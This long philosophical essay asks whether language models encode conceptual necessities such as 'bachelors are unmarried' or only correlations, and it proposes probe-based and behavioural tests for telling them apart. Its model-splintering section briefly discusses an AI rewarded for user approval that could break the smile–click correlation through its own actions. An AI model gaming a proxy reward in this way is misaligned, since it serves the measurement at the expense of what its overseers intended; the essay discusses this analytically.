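# Whether learned models encode conceptual necessities or only correlations

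## What separates a necessary relation from a regular one

A conceptual necessity is a relation that holds in every conceivable case because of what the concepts are. For example, bachelors are unmarried and squares have four sides. A correlation is a pattern in the data, and it may have no exceptions and still could have been otherwise. For example, every swan that Europeans had seen before they reached Australia was white. Machine-learning systems learn from data, and researchers and philosophers disagree about whether these systems encode the difference between the two kinds of relation, and about how anyone could find out by examining their internals.

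Take 1,000 invented records of adults in some town, 300 of them bachelors. Each record has a column for marital status and a column for phone ownership. All 300 bachelors are unmarried, and all 300 own a phone:

$$P(\text{unmarried} \mid \text{bachelor}) = 300/300 = 1$$

$$P(\text{owns a phone} \mid \text{bachelor}) = 300/300 = 1$$

All 300 bachelors in the table have a "yes" in both the unmarried column and the phone column, so any statistic computed from one column on those rows is the same for the other. But a bachelor could easily be without a phone, perhaps because he dropped it in a river last week. Adding him as record 1,001 would lower the frequency of phone ownership among bachelors to 300/301, about 0.997, and there would be nothing odd about that. If record 1,001 instead listed a married bachelor, the clerk would correct the record or ask what "bachelor" meant on the form, rather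 than lower the frequency.

More records can't show that a relation is necessary rather than merely regular. If the 300 bachelors are a random sample, finding no exceptions shows only, at 95% confidence, that fewer than about 1 bachelor in 100 lacks a phone. Three million bachelors without an exception would lower that limit to about one in a million. Even if every bachelor has a phone because the council gives one to every adult, the relation could still have failed, since the council could have voted against it.

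The phone relation lacks counterfactual support. A generalisation has counterfactual support if it would also hold of cases that never occurred. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) contrasts two generalisations that may both be true. The first is that no emerald has ever decorated a royal crown, which would have been false if some ruler had had different taste. The second is that nothing travels faster than light, which would have stayed true if there had been more objects in the universe, or if some had moved in other directions.

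### Kinds of necessity

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Modality* gives standard, though disputed, definitions of several kinds of necessity. A statement is logically necessary in a system of logic if it is an axiom or follows from the axioms by the system's rules, for example "if it is raining, then it is raining". It is conceptually necessary if the conceptual truths rule out its denial, as they rule out a triangle without three sides. The bachelor relation is necessary in this sense. A statement is metaphysically necessary if it is true in every possible world, meaning every complete way things could have been. The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that people can learn some of these truths only from experience. Gold has atomic number 79, and a substance with a different number would not be gold however much it looked like it, but nobody could have discovered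 this by reflecting on the word. A statement is naturally necessary if the laws of nature require it to be true, for example that nothing travels faster than light.

Correia's *On the Reduction of Necessity to Essence* describes a proposal by Kit Fine that puts most of these in one scheme. A logical necessity is true in virtue of the nature of all logical concepts, a conceptual necessity in virtue of the nature of all concepts, and a metaphysical necessity in virtue of the nature of all things. On this reading, each class includes the one before it. Philosophers often treat natural necessity as the weakest kind, a class that includes all the others, though some hold that the laws of nature could not have been different, which would make natural necessity the same as metaphysical necessity.

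The question about learned models concerns conceptual necessity, and the other kinds matter mainly because they are easy to mistake for it. A model that treats "copper expands when heated" as firmer than "swans are white" has learned a useful distinction, but this is not evidence that it treats "bachelors are unmarried" as a conceptual necessity. The gold example shows that a relation learned from data can be necessary even if the data don't show that it is.

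Hume and Kant both made versions of that last point, arguing in different ways that the senses seem to show what is actual and not what must be. A model trained on the town's records would be in the same position. A model trained on text is in a slightly better one, because its data also includes definitions and words like "cannot" and "must". A large part of the dispute is whether copying the word "must" matters much.

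### How a language model learns, and how people look inside it

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic with adjustable numbers in it, the weights. A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next token is, a token being a word or a piece of one. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, write this as

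$$P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{token}_1, \dots, \text{token}_{i-1})$$

During training, a program runs text through the network, compares the network's predicted probabilities with the token that came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave that token, so a probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69 and a probability of 0.99 gives 0.01. The program repeats this over a collection of text that often contains trillions of words. Developers then turn the resulting text-completer into a chatbot by training it further on sample conversations and on people's rankings of its answers.

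The penalty depends on which word comes next, not on why. A network gets the same kind of credit for continuing "He was a bachelor, so he had no ..." with "wife" as for continuing "He was a bachelor, so his flat was a ..." with "mess", although meaning settles the first and a stereotype settles the second. It doesn't follow that the network can contain only correlations. Millière and Buckner call the general form of this inference the redescription fallacy, which confuses the objective that shaped a system with a complete description of what the system does. Rejecting the inference removes an argument against conceptual necessity in models, but evidence in favour has to come from examining trained networks.

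The network turns each token into a list of numbers, and every layer recomputes the list using the surrounding tokens. The list at one layer for a given input is a hidden state, which researchers treat as a point in a high-dimensional space. A direction is a line in that space along which some property appears to vary. For example, sentences with a singular subject might lie towards one end and sentences with a plural subject towards the other.

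Researchers test whether a hidden state carries a property by training a probe, a simple classifier that takes hidden states as input. Millière and Buckner use grammatical number as their example. After "The keys to the cabinet", the verb must be "are", although the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. A researcher collects hidden states from many sentences whose subjects are labeled singular or plural, trains the probe on some of them and tests it on the rest. If the probe does well in the test, the hidden states contain information about number.

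It does not follow that the network uses the information. Showing that requires intervening on the network. Millière and Buckner cite work by Lasri and colleagues, who erased number information from a model's hidden states and found that its verbs stopped agreeing properly with their subjects. In steering, researchers instead add a direction to the hidden state during a run and check whether the output changes as expected, here from "is" to "are". The best-known intervention of this kind was on Othello-GPT, a network trained only on moves from the board game Othello.

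A successful probe also doesn't show that its label is right. Levinstein and Herrmann, whose work Millière and Buckner also describe, tested probes meant to separate true statements from false ones. The probes did worse than chance on negations of the statements used in training, so they had presumably detected something that only correlated with truth in the training set. A probe for necessity would run the same risk. The necessary statements a researcher would collect are mostly short, definitional and common in textbooks, so a probe could score very well by detecting textbook style. In the records example, a probe for "unmarried" and a probe for "owns a phone" could both be right every time on text about the town's bachelors.

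A sparse autoencoder helps when researchers don't know in advance which property to look for. This second network learns to represent a hidden state with a few active features out of many (forty out of thirty thousand, say) and to rebuild the original state from them. People then name each feature after the texts on which it is most active. Labeling a feature "bachelor" therefore implies more than researchers have shown at that point, which is only that the feature tends to be active on text about bachelors.

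The most ambitious thing to look for is a world model, an internal structure that represents the things, states and rules of some domain and that the network uses to predict it. Definitions vary. Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* relays a useful scale from Jacob Andreas of MIT, with the solar system as the domain. A look-up table holds fixed answers to fixed queries. A map shows which planet is closest to the Sun, and an orrery, a model with moving parts, shows where the planets will stand relative to each other tomorrow. Only a simulator can show how Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five percent more massive. That case never occurred, so a network with a simulator inside would have real counterfactual support for its predictions. Even then, a gravitational simulator captures only natural necessity, not conceptual necessities such as a triangle having three sides.

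### Behaviour, representation and reliability

When people argue over whether a model "has" the relation between bachelor and unmarried, they are often arguing about different things:

1. Does the model behave as if the relation were necessary? It might continue a story about a bachelor without a phone in the ordinary way, and object to a story about a married one.
2. Does the model represent the relation as necessary? Something inside it would then differ between bachelor–unmarried and bachelor–phone, and the difference would affect what it does.
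3. Will the relation in fact hold on new inputs?

Whether a relation is necessary, whether a model encodes it as necessary, and whether the model says it is necessary can vary in most combinations. Philosophers have written "all bachelors are unmarried" so many times that a model could reproduce it from memory, with "necessarily" in front. Millière and Buckner treat performance on a task as defeasible evidence of competence for this sort of reason, and they add that failure is weak evidence too, since something unrelated to the ability may interfere. A network trained only on old European books might well encode white as part of what a swan is, and so be wrong about the black swans in Perth. Copper expands when heated whether or not any network marks the relation as special.

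People usually inspect a model's behaviour and representations to judge its reliability, but they can't test every input. If a relation follows from the concepts, they don't need to check unseen cases separately, whereas a relation that rests on frequency needs checking again whenever circumstances change. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) mentions an image classifier that seemed good at detecting pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, until researchers found that it was detecting chest drains. Chest drains are the treatment for pneumothorax, so the classifier was picking out patients whom doctors had already diagnosed. Mitchell describes a similar failure in language that is close to the worst case for this subject, because the model's task was to judge whether one sentence logically implies another. It scored very well on the standard test, largely by using surface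 cues such as how many words the two sentences shared, and its score dropped dramatically on sentences where those cues didn't help.

Every bachelor is necessarily unmarried, but a feature labeled "bachelor" may activate on something that isn't a bachelor. So even a real conceptual necessity doesn't let someone inspecting the model infer "unmarried" from that feature's activation alone.

### Model splintering

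Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI whom Mitchell quotes, holds that a network trained to predict text well learns "a compressed, abstract, usable representation" of the world behind the text. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, go further. They expect efficient concepts to depend more on the world than on the learner, so different networks would converge on many concepts that people already use. If this hopeful view is right, an engineer could find "human being" or "harm" in a network, check it, and build a rule on it.

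In AXRP's *18 – Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, Armstrong describes model splintering as what happens when the features or concepts underlying a goal break down. His example is the ether. When physicists gave it up, the results they had stated in terms of it did not all become false, but someone had to find a new framework and restate them in it.

Franklin and colleagues illustrate the idea with death. On their account, death before the twentieth century meant that the heart had stopped, and this definition worked because a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain all occurred together. Then surgeons learned to stop a heart and restart it, so a police AI with the old concept would arrest heart-transplant surgeons for multiple killings.

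*Reward splintering for AI design* works through a smaller case, in which an AI earns a reward when people click "I'm happy with that interaction". It later acquires a feature for whether they smiled. Smiles and clicks coincide almost perfectly in the training data, so it is impossible to tell from that data which one the reward was for. The correlation then breaks when some people smile but leave before the survey, and others are bored and click at random. Worse, a system with enough influence may break such a correlation by its own actions, which makes past frequencies a poor guide where the stakes are highest.

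Franklin and colleagues seem too quick to conclude that all human concepts, except those that mathematics can formalise, refer to collections of correlated features. If they were right, a model would have only correlations to encode outside mathematics, which would nearly settle the matter. But the relation between two concepts can hold even when it is unclear whether either applies. Suppose a man married under a law that his new country doesn't recognise. It is unclear whether he is a bachelor, but it is unclear in just the same way whether he is unmarried, and deciding one question decides the other. A stopped heart and death were not related in this way. Surgeons learned to stop a patient's heart without killing the patient, and people kept the word "death" for what still mattered.

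The link that failed had served as a definition. A doctor in 1850 might have called it true by meaning, as confidently as anyone now would say that bachelors are unmarried.

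## Accounts of conceptual necessity and the tests they suggest

The doctor's confidence in 1850 was a poor guide to whether the link between a stopped heart and death could fail. Philosophers have proposed better signs of a necessary relation, and researchers can turn each one into a test for a learned model.

### Hume on habit

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume divided everything people reason about into relations of ideas and matters of fact. Arithmetic and geometry consist of relations of ideas, such as that three times five equals half of thirty. Anyone can work this out by thinking, whatever the world contains. A matter of fact can be denied without contradiction. Someone who expects the sun not to rise tomorrow is almost certainly wrong, but he isn't contradicting himself.

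Hume classed causes and effects as matters of fact. When one billiard ball strikes another, an observer sees the first ball move and then the second, but sees nothing that forces the second to move. Both balls could have stopped instead. The observer learns from experience that one sort of event regularly follows another, which Hume called constant conjunction. After enough collisions, he expects the second ball to move as soon as the first approaches. Hume thought the idea that one event *must* follow the other came entirely from this habit.

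Hume's account of habit fairly describes a network trained to predict the next token, which also acquires its expectations through repetition, so a strong expectation is poor evidence of necessity. Hume remarked that people fail to notice habit where it is strongest, and suppose they could have worked out the result without experience. If a model gives "unmarried" a probability of 0.9999 in a sentence about a bachelor, many repetitions would explain that probability as well as a grasp of the concept would.

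Hume's remark about eggs suggests a better test. Eggs look alike, but people rely on the taste of the next one only after a long run of similar eggs. If reasoning alone produced that confidence, one egg would be enough, because later eggs add nothing new to reason from. A researcher can therefore measure how a model's confidence changes with the number of examples. Suppose a prompt defines an invented word, "a dax is an unmarried dentist", and then describes several daxes who all own boats. A model that encodes the relation between "dax" and "unmarried" should be fully confident that the first dax is unmarried, and further examples should not change that confidence. Its confidence that the next dax owns a boat should start low and rise with each boat owner. If a model has learned only correlations, its confidence in both properties should rise with more examples.

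The test isn't conclusive. A chemist who measures the melting point of one pure sample expects the next to melt at the same temperature, even though a melting point is a matter of fact rather than a conceptual necessity. A model could also have learned that writers usually stick to their own definitions, which is a regularity in text.

### Goodman's coins

Nelson Goodman, a twentieth-century American philosopher, looked for a difference among factual generalisations. Suppose every coin in his pocket on a certain day is silver. A copper penny would not have turned to silver if he had put it in the pocket. But a copper bar that is never heated would have expanded if somebody had heated it. The law that copper expands when heated therefore has counterfactual support, which the generalisation about the pocket lacks.

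The town's records allow a direct version of this test, using a married man with no phone. If he had been a bachelor, would he have been unmarried, and would he have owned a phone? A model that encodes only the correlations should answer yes to both questions, since all 300 bachelors in the records are unmarried and own phones. One that encodes the conceptual necessity should answer yes about marriage and "not necessarily" about the phone.

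Such questions are hard to ask well because their answers can depend on unstated conditions. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars discusses Goodman's example of a match that would have lit if someone had scratched it. Neither logic nor any law of nature implies that the match will light from the scratching alone. The speaker also assumes that the match is well made, dry enough and surrounded by oxygen. A model asked whether the match would have lit may answer no only because the prompt didn't rule out a wet match. The bachelor question needs no such background, and a researcher could look for this difference in a model.

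Maudlin points out in *A Modest Proposal* that the claim that laws "support" counterfactuals can also mean two things. It may be a claim about the world, or it may be a claim about belief, that people who accept "all Fs are Gs" as a law will generally also accept that some other thing would have been a G had it been an F. Questioning a model can only establish the claim about belief. The network trained on old European books would presumably agree that a particular goose would have been white if it had been a swan, but this would be evidence only about the network.

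A bigger limitation here is that "copper expands when heated" and "bachelors are unmarried" both pass the test. To tell them apart, a researcher has to suppose different laws of nature, under which copper might shrink when heated but bachelors would still be unmarried.

On the standard theory, a counterfactual is true if its second part holds in the closest possible worlds where its first part holds. No possible world contains a married bachelor, so every counterfactual about what would happen if a bachelor were married counts as true. Williamson, in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, gives the example of whales, which are by nature mammals and presumably could not have been fish. The theory makes it true both that if whales were fish they would behave differently and that if whales were fish they would behave just as they do. A model's answers would therefore fit the theory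 even if they included both that a married bachelor would have a wife and that he would not, or if they were yes to every such question. It is more useful to check whether the model's answer challenges the question.

### Kant and the Apperception Engine

Immanuel Kant agreed with Hume that experience never shows that anything must be so, but he thought people know some necessary truths. He concluded that they had not learned these truths from experience. Kant took necessity and strict universality as the marks of a priori knowledge, which doesn't rest on experience. A strictly universal statement allows no possible exception, whereas people believed "all swans are white" only because they had not yet found an exception.

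Some of this knowledge comes from analysing concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* (2003) describes two accounts that Kant gave of it. The first concerns what a concept contains. For example, the concept of a body contains the idea of taking up space, but not the idea of being heavy. On the second, denying an analytic judgement produces a contradiction. The two accounts give different results for "bachelors are unmarried or the moon is blue". This follows from "bachelors are unmarried", so denying it is also contradictory, but the concept of a bachelor contains nothing about the moon.

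The contradiction account is easier to test. "Not all pediatricians are doctors" sounds like a misuse of words, while "not all pediatricians are rich" is an ordinary factual claim, and a model can respond differently to the two. The containment account faces an objection from Gottlob Frege and others that applies directly to networks. Many people can't think of Columbus without thinking that he discovered America, but he isn't the discoverer of America by definition. Two features in a network that always activate together might likewise be linked only by association.

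Kant thought that other necessities, including 7 + 5 = 12, come from the way the mind combines things. He held that the mind has to assemble what the senses deliver into a single coherent experience, following rules that it supplies itself. Evans's *The Apperception Engine* describes an attempt to base a machine-learning system on this part of Kant's psychology.

The system is not a neural network. As Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2019), in *Making sense of sensory input*, explain, it searches for a short program, or theory, that would generate a given sequence of sensor readings. A theory consists of some objects and properties, the facts at the start, rules for what happens next, and constraints on what can be true together. It must also meet four conditions of unity:

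- A chain of relations connects any two objects.
- Every property or relation appears in some constraint.
- The facts at any one time satisfy all the constraints.
- Causal rules connect each moment to the next.

One of their examples has two sensors, *a* and *b*, each of which is on or off at each of ten time steps. Some readings are missing, including both readings at the first step and both at the last. The constraint is

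$$\forall X:\ \text{on}(X) \oplus \text{off}(X)$$

which means that for every sensor X, exactly one of "on" and "off" holds. A sensor can't be neither, so a theory has to fill in the missing readings. A sensor can't be both, so a new fact replaces the old one. This matters because the engine carries every fact forward until something incompatible with it becomes true. Without the constraint, "*a* is on" would stay true after *a* had switched off, and facts would simply pile up. With it, Evans and colleagues give a theory in which each sensor runs through three hidden states that make it on, on and then off, with the two sensors out of step. Running this theory fills every gap: both sensors are on at the first and last steps, *a* is off at step 5, and *b* is off at step 9.

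Evans and colleagues also require strict universality. They don't allow a rule or constraint to name a particular object, so no theory can make an exception for sensor *b*.

They tried the engine on five kinds of problem, and counted an answer as correct only if every hidden value was right:

| Domain | What the engine had to work out | Problems | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cellular automata | The next state of eleven on/off cells in a ring | 256 | 97.3% |
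| Rhythms and tunes | How loud each drum or note is at the next step | 30 | 73.3% |
| Letter puzzles | The next letter in a series such as a, b, b, c, c, d, d | 30 | 76.7% |
| Binding | The next readings of light and touch sensors on the same cells | 20 | 85.0% |
| Occlusion | Where moving objects are while others hide them | 20 | 90.0% |

Each input was under 300 bits. The cellular automata problems did not specify which cells were neighbours, and the engine introduced a relation for "immediately to the right of" to explain the readings. It clearly outperformed two small neural networks trained on the same short sequences, though that comparison has little bearing on current language models, which are trained on trillions of words before they attempt such puzzles. *Evaluating the Apperception Engine* (2020) reports that performance fell noticeably when the researchers removed any one of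 the unity conditions.

But the researchers supply the constraint that "on" excludes "off", along with any other constraints on sensor properties, as part of the problem, so the engine did not learn it from the readings. They also build in the requirement that every property have a constraint. Kant would have expected this. The engine does select constraints for the properties it invents, such as the hidden states, but the data don't determine them. For the same sequence of readings, it found one theory with two hidden states per sensor, and later another with no hidden states and an invented third sensor.

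A theory can also satisfy the constraints by memorising the data. Evans and colleagues construct a theory of a sensor that simply alternates between on and off. The theory gives each of the seven time steps its own hidden state, so it is a look-up table, yet it meets all four conditions. The engine avoids such theories because it also selects for short ones.

A reader can see in the engine's theory which relations are constraints and which are rules about what happens next. A neural network has no such list, so a Kantian test has to rely on the network's behavior. If the network has learned the constraint that a sensor cannot be both on and off, it should apply that constraint to a new kind of sensor before seeing any readings, and it should treat a report of "on and off at once" as a fault in the report. If it has learned only the correlation, it should be less sure about the new sensor,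 and after enough such reports it should come to expect more of them.

### Carnap's meaning postulates

Rudolf Carnap, a German-born philosopher and logician, defined necessity without saying anything about minds. Start with three simple sentences about one man: Tom is a bachelor, Tom is married, Tom owns a phone. A state description is a complete list that includes each simple sentence or its negation, so here there are 2³ = 8 of them. Then add a meaning postulate, a rule that records how two words relate:

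$$\forall x\,(\text{Bachelor}(x) \rightarrow \neg\text{Married}(x))$$

The postulate removes the two state descriptions in which Tom is a married bachelor, one with a phone and one without. A sentence is necessary if it is true in all six that remain. "If Tom is a bachelor, he is unmarried" is therefore necessary, but "If Tom is a bachelor, he owns a phone" is not, because it is false in one of them, where Tom is an unmarried bachelor without a phone.

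Postulates can handle relations that definitions can't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frege's method was to replace words with their definitions and see whether the result was a truth of logic. "All pediatricians are doctors" becomes "all doctors that specialize on children are doctors", which stays true whatever nouns one substitutes. The method fails for "Red things are coloured", because there seems to be nothing to add to "coloured" that would define "red", except red itself. Carnap can simply postulate that whatever is red is coloured, and that if Bob is married to Sue then Sue is married to Bob. But stating a necessity as a postulate doesn't explain it, and W. V. O. Quine objected that there is no principled difference between postulates and other firmly held beliefs.

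Carnap's definition makes precise what a conditional probability of 1 leaves out. A probability distribution assigns weights to the permitted state descriptions. In the town's records the bachelor without a phone has a weight of zero, so P(owns a phone | bachelor) = 1, but he is still on the list and could move in tomorrow. The married bachelor isn't on the list, so there is nothing to give a weight to. In a finite case like this one,

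$$\text{“if } A \text{ then } B\text{” is necessary} \iff P(B \mid A) = 1 \text{ for every } P \text{ with } P(A) > 0$$

where P ranges over all distributions on the permitted state descriptions. The reason is simple. If some permitted state description has A without B, putting all the weight on it brings the conditional probability down to 0. If there is none, no choice of weights can bring it below 1.

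The corresponding test is to change the distribution and check which conditional probabilities change. A researcher could give the model records from a town where no bachelor has a phone, or one where every bachelor is a dentist. The model's P(owns a phone | bachelor) should change to match the town, while its P(unmarried | bachelor) should stay the same. No finite number of towns covers every distribution, but the researcher can pick towns where the correlations the model might be using don't hold.

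The function that turns a language model's internal scores into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero, so no output corresponds exactly to a state description that is missing from the list. A married bachelor gets a tiny probability, but so do strange but possible things, such as a bachelor who keeps a walrus. The size of the probability is therefore little help in distinguishing the impossible from the unlikely. A story about a man who has just bought a walrus should make the walrus-keeping bachelor much more probable, but no story should do the same for the married bachelor unless it changes what "bachelor" means.

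### Inferences that survive added premises

Sellars, and later the American philosopher Robert Brandom, started from what people do with sentences. On their view, called inferentialism, the content of a concept is the set of inferences it licenses and excludes. Someone who has the concept of an apple can infer "this is a fruit" from "this is an apple", and won't accept both that the apple is red and that it is green. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, describe the step from apple to fruit as a material inference, one that is good because of what the words mean rather than its logical form. Sellars thought the inference was good without the premise "all apples are fruit", which a formal logician would say the speaker had left out.

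Most material inferences can be defeated by adding a premise. In Arai and Tsugawa's example, the inference from "I have twenty dollars" to "I can buy a paperback that costs twenty dollars" fails if there is no bookshop nearby. Similarly, we can infer that a match will light if struck, but not if we learn that it is wet. Brandom holds that knowing which added premises would defeat an inference is part of understanding the concepts in it.

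The inference from "Tom is a bachelor" to "Tom is unmarried" still holds if we learn that Tom is ninety, that he is engaged, and that his phone is in a river. The fact about the phone does defeat the inference from "Tom is a bachelor" to "Tom owns a working phone", though Tom is still a bachelor. But anyone who accepts that Tom got married yesterday takes back the claim that he is a bachelor, rather than treating him as a bachelor who is an exception to the rule.

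A researcher can tell a model that Tom is a bachelor, add premises one at a time, and check which earlier claims the model retracts. If the model encodes the necessity that bachelors are unmarried, then once it accepts that Tom is married, it should stop calling him a bachelor and retract whatever it inferred from that, such as that he has no wife to phone. If it encodes only a correlation, it might lower the probability of "unmarried" but still describe Tom as a bachelor in every other respect. This test seems more informative than asking whether bachelors are necessarily unmarried, because the model has to apply the change to sentences that may not be in any textbook.

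The test won't give a sharp boundary for conceptual necessity, and Sellars would not have wanted one. He counted inferences that rest on laws of nature as part of a concept's content, so someone who did not expect copper to expand when heated would have a less complete concept of copper. The test gives an inferentialist a scale of robustness, with the bachelor example near one end and the paperback example near the other.

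### Whether inferentialism fits language models

Arai and Tsugawa argue that inferentialism suits language models better than theories on which meaning depends on how words relate to the world. A language model learns inferences from how people use words, not from programmed rules of logic, and a model trained only on text has no other access to things such as apples. This much is plausible, though they offer arguments and no experiments.

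Arai and Tsugawa go on to claim that a model cannot tell conceptual necessities from contingent facts. "All bachelors are unmarried" and "brown cows are dangerous" both appear unlabeled in the training text, and the model processes them by the same mechanism. The conclusion doesn't follow, because one learning process can produce different results from different data. People often write about placid brown cows, but they write about married bachelors mostly in jokes and philosophy papers, and they correct anyone who uses the phrase seriously. The argument comes very close to committing the redescription fallacy, which Arai and Tsugawa warn against early in their paper.

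The claim also undermines their own case. If a model did not distinguish what "bachelor" excludes from what is merely rare among bachelors, it would lack part of the content that Brandom requires, and inferentialism would fit it badly. They do suggest looking for exclusion in the attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Some of these, called suppression heads, make an earlier token less likely to appear again. That looks like the wrong behaviour, because after "this apple is red" a suppression head would make "red" less likely, when incompatibility should make "green" less likely.

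Another of their arguments also helps distinguish factual errors from changes in meaning, which is more than they need it to do. If someone replaced every "apples are red" in the training data with "apples are rainbow-colored", the model would probably come to agree, and they take this as evidence that it has no guaranteed connection to the world. That model would be wrong about apples. If someone instead rewrote all the data so that bachelors had wives and wedding anniversaries, the data would still determine the outcome, but the model would more naturally count as using "bachelor" to mean "husband" than as being wrong about bachelors.

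The more serious objection to applying inferentialism here comes from Brandom's own work. He held that a regularity in what people do doesn't capture the difference between what they do and what is correct. Suppose most writers reason that since all roses are flowers and some flowers fade quickly, some roses fade quickly. The inference is invalid, but a model that reproduces it has predicted the text well. A person who calls Tom a bachelor is committed to his being unmarried even if she never thinks of it, and other people can hold her to it. It isn't obvious that anything commits a model in this way.

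Arai and Tsugawa reply that training on human feedback supplies the missing norms. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. The language model then learns to produce answers that score well. For one comparison the reward model's penalty is

$$L = -\ln \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where x is the prompt, y_w the answer the rater preferred, y_l the other answer, r the score, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, the penalty is about 0.13, and if it scores 2 points lower, about 2.13. Arai and Tsugawa compare a bad rating to a sanction, the kind of response by which a community enforces its norms.

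However, the formula doesn't depend on whether the rater was right. If raters like the argument about roses because it sounds convincing, training will reward it. Feedback adds a regularity in what people approve of to the regularity in what they write, and Brandom's complaint applies to both. Arai and Tsugawa reply that a practice can look like a mere disposition from outside while its participants follow it as a norm. That may well be right about people, but it applies to a model only if the model is a participant, and they leave open whether models use concepts in reasoning at all. They also acknowledge a mismatch between inferentialism, which deals with whole sentences, and networks, which compute with lists of continuous values.

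The objection matters less to someone who wants to rely on a model than it does to Brandom. An engineer can measure whether a model still infers "unmarried" from "bachelor" when the premises are unfamiliar, without settling whether the model is committed to anything. The objection matters more when someone challenges the model's answer. A person who follows a norm withdraws a bad inference and stands by a good one, whereas a model that raters have rewarded for agreeableness might withdraw both. To test this, one user could respond to the model's conclusion that Tom is unmarried by objecting that he had a wedding last week, and another by objecting that he is ninety. The model should change its answer only in response to the first objection.

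## Objections from Quine, Putnam, Kripke and Fodor

A test that contrasts Tom's wedding with his ninetieth birthday assumes that being unmarried is part of the concept of a bachelor and being young is not. Quine, Putnam, Kripke and Fodor denied that concepts have such parts, or that these parts explain every necessary truth. If concepts have no such parts, finding no trace of conceptual necessity in a network does not reveal a defect.

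### Quine's circle

In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, Quine (1951) asked what people mean when they call a sentence analytic, or true in virtue of meaning. He didn't object to truths of logic such as "No unmarried man is married". But "No bachelor is married" becomes a truth of logic only when we replace "bachelor" with its synonym "unmarried man", which is Frege's method. So Quine needed to know what makes two expressions synonymous, and he tried several answers.

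Quine argued that dictionary definitions can't explain what makes two expressions synonymous. A dictionary that defines "bachelor" as "unmarried man" reports that English speakers already use the two expressions in the same way, so the entry is only evidence that they are synonyms. Quine allowed an exception for a new word that someone introduces purely as an abbreviation, which would cover the invented "dax" for "unmarried dentist".

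He then considered whether two expressions are synonymous if swapping one for the other never turns a truth into a falsehood. This test is too easy to pass. Suppose every creature with a heart has a kidney, and vice versa. In a language that can only describe which things have which properties, swapping "creature with a heart" for "creature with a kidney" would never make a true sentence false, although the phrases differ in meaning. In the town's records, "bachelor" and "bachelor with a phone" pass the same test.

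Adding the word "necessarily" to the language excludes such cases. "Necessarily, all and only bachelors are bachelors" is true, and it stays true if "unmarried men" replaces the second "bachelors". The matching sentence about hearts and kidneys becomes false. But this works only if "necessarily" applies to the analytic sentences and no others, and "analytic" was the word that Quine wanted to explain. The explanations run in a circle, with each term relying on the next:

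$$\text{analytic} \rightarrow \text{synonymous} \rightarrow \text{interchangeable} \rightarrow \text{“necessarily”} \rightarrow \text{analytic}$$

Quine argued that Carnap's meaning postulates don't remove the circularity in defining analyticity, because calling some true sentences "rules" doesn't explain what is special about them.

Quine's objection applies to anyone choosing labels to train a probe for conceptual necessity. The researcher needs a list of necessary sentences and a list of contingent ones, and can defend the choice only by citing dictionaries, synonyms or a feeling that the opposite is impossible. Even if the probe works very well, it would show only that the network's hidden states encode whatever guided the person who wrote the lists, which Quine suspected was often just obviousness.

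### Degrees of entrenchment

Another explanation of synonymy, popular in 1951, was that two sentences are synonymous if the same experiences count for and against both. An analytic sentence would then be one that every experience confirms. Quine replied that experience doesn't test sentences one at a time. If a thermometer shows 40 degrees on a snowy morning, people can decide that the thermometer is faulty, or they can give up the theory behind it or the belief that snow is cold.

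Quine pictured a person's beliefs as a network that touches experience only at its edges. Someone who walks down Elm Street and sees no brick houses will give up the belief "there are brick houses on Elm Street" and very little else. He won't give up arithmetic, because too many other beliefs depend on it. Yet he could keep his belief about the houses by deciding that he had hallucinated, and Quine thought he could in principle give up even a law of logic. Some people had already proposed dropping the law that every statement is either true or not true, in order to simplify quantum mechanics. On this view, "bachelors are unmarried" and "bachelors own phones" differ only in how entrenched they are, meaning how much else would have to change before someone gave them up.

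Quine later came to see even the exception for new abbreviations as temporary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this view with Newton. If Newton had introduced F = ma as a definition of force, physicists would still have kept or dropped it according to how well the rest of physics worked. The definition of "dax" could be treated the same way if a science of daxes ever developed, though it is hard to imagine one.

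Entrenchment doesn't match the cases it is supposed to explain. "There have been black dogs" is about as entrenched as a belief can be, because to give it up a person would have to distrust their memory, every photograph of a black dog and most of the people they know. But they can easily imagine a world without black dogs. Nobody can imagine a fortnight of three weeks, even though "A fortnight is two weeks" is a trivial matter of wording that people could change.

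Mathematics is another problem, because scientists have made virtually no revisions to it in response to observations, according to the same encyclopedia entry. Mathematicians developed non-Euclidean geometry purely conceptually in the nineteenth century, and Einstein argued only that it described actual space better. The usual theory of how evidence supports beliefs also relies on probability, which assigns logical and mathematical truths a probability of 1 before any evidence. So a researcher measuring entrenchment everywhere, including in arithmetic, would need some arithmetic that was not open to revision.

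### Disbelief and incomprehension

Grice and Strawson (1956), in *In Defense of a Dogma*, argued that Quine asked for too much when he wanted a strict definition of "analytic" that used none of the related words. Nobody can define "morally wrong" without words like "blameworthy" either, and few people conclude that the phrase is meaningless. They also pointed out that people who use "analytic" and "synthetic" largely agree about which sentences each word fits, including sentences they have never seen before, which they could not do if they had only memorised a list.

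Grice and Strawson admitted that a shared mistake could produce the same agreement, though they thought this unlikely. The possibility is much more serious for a language model, because a network that learns from people's writing would presumably copy how they sort new sentences, whether those people were responding to meaning or to a shared illusion about it.

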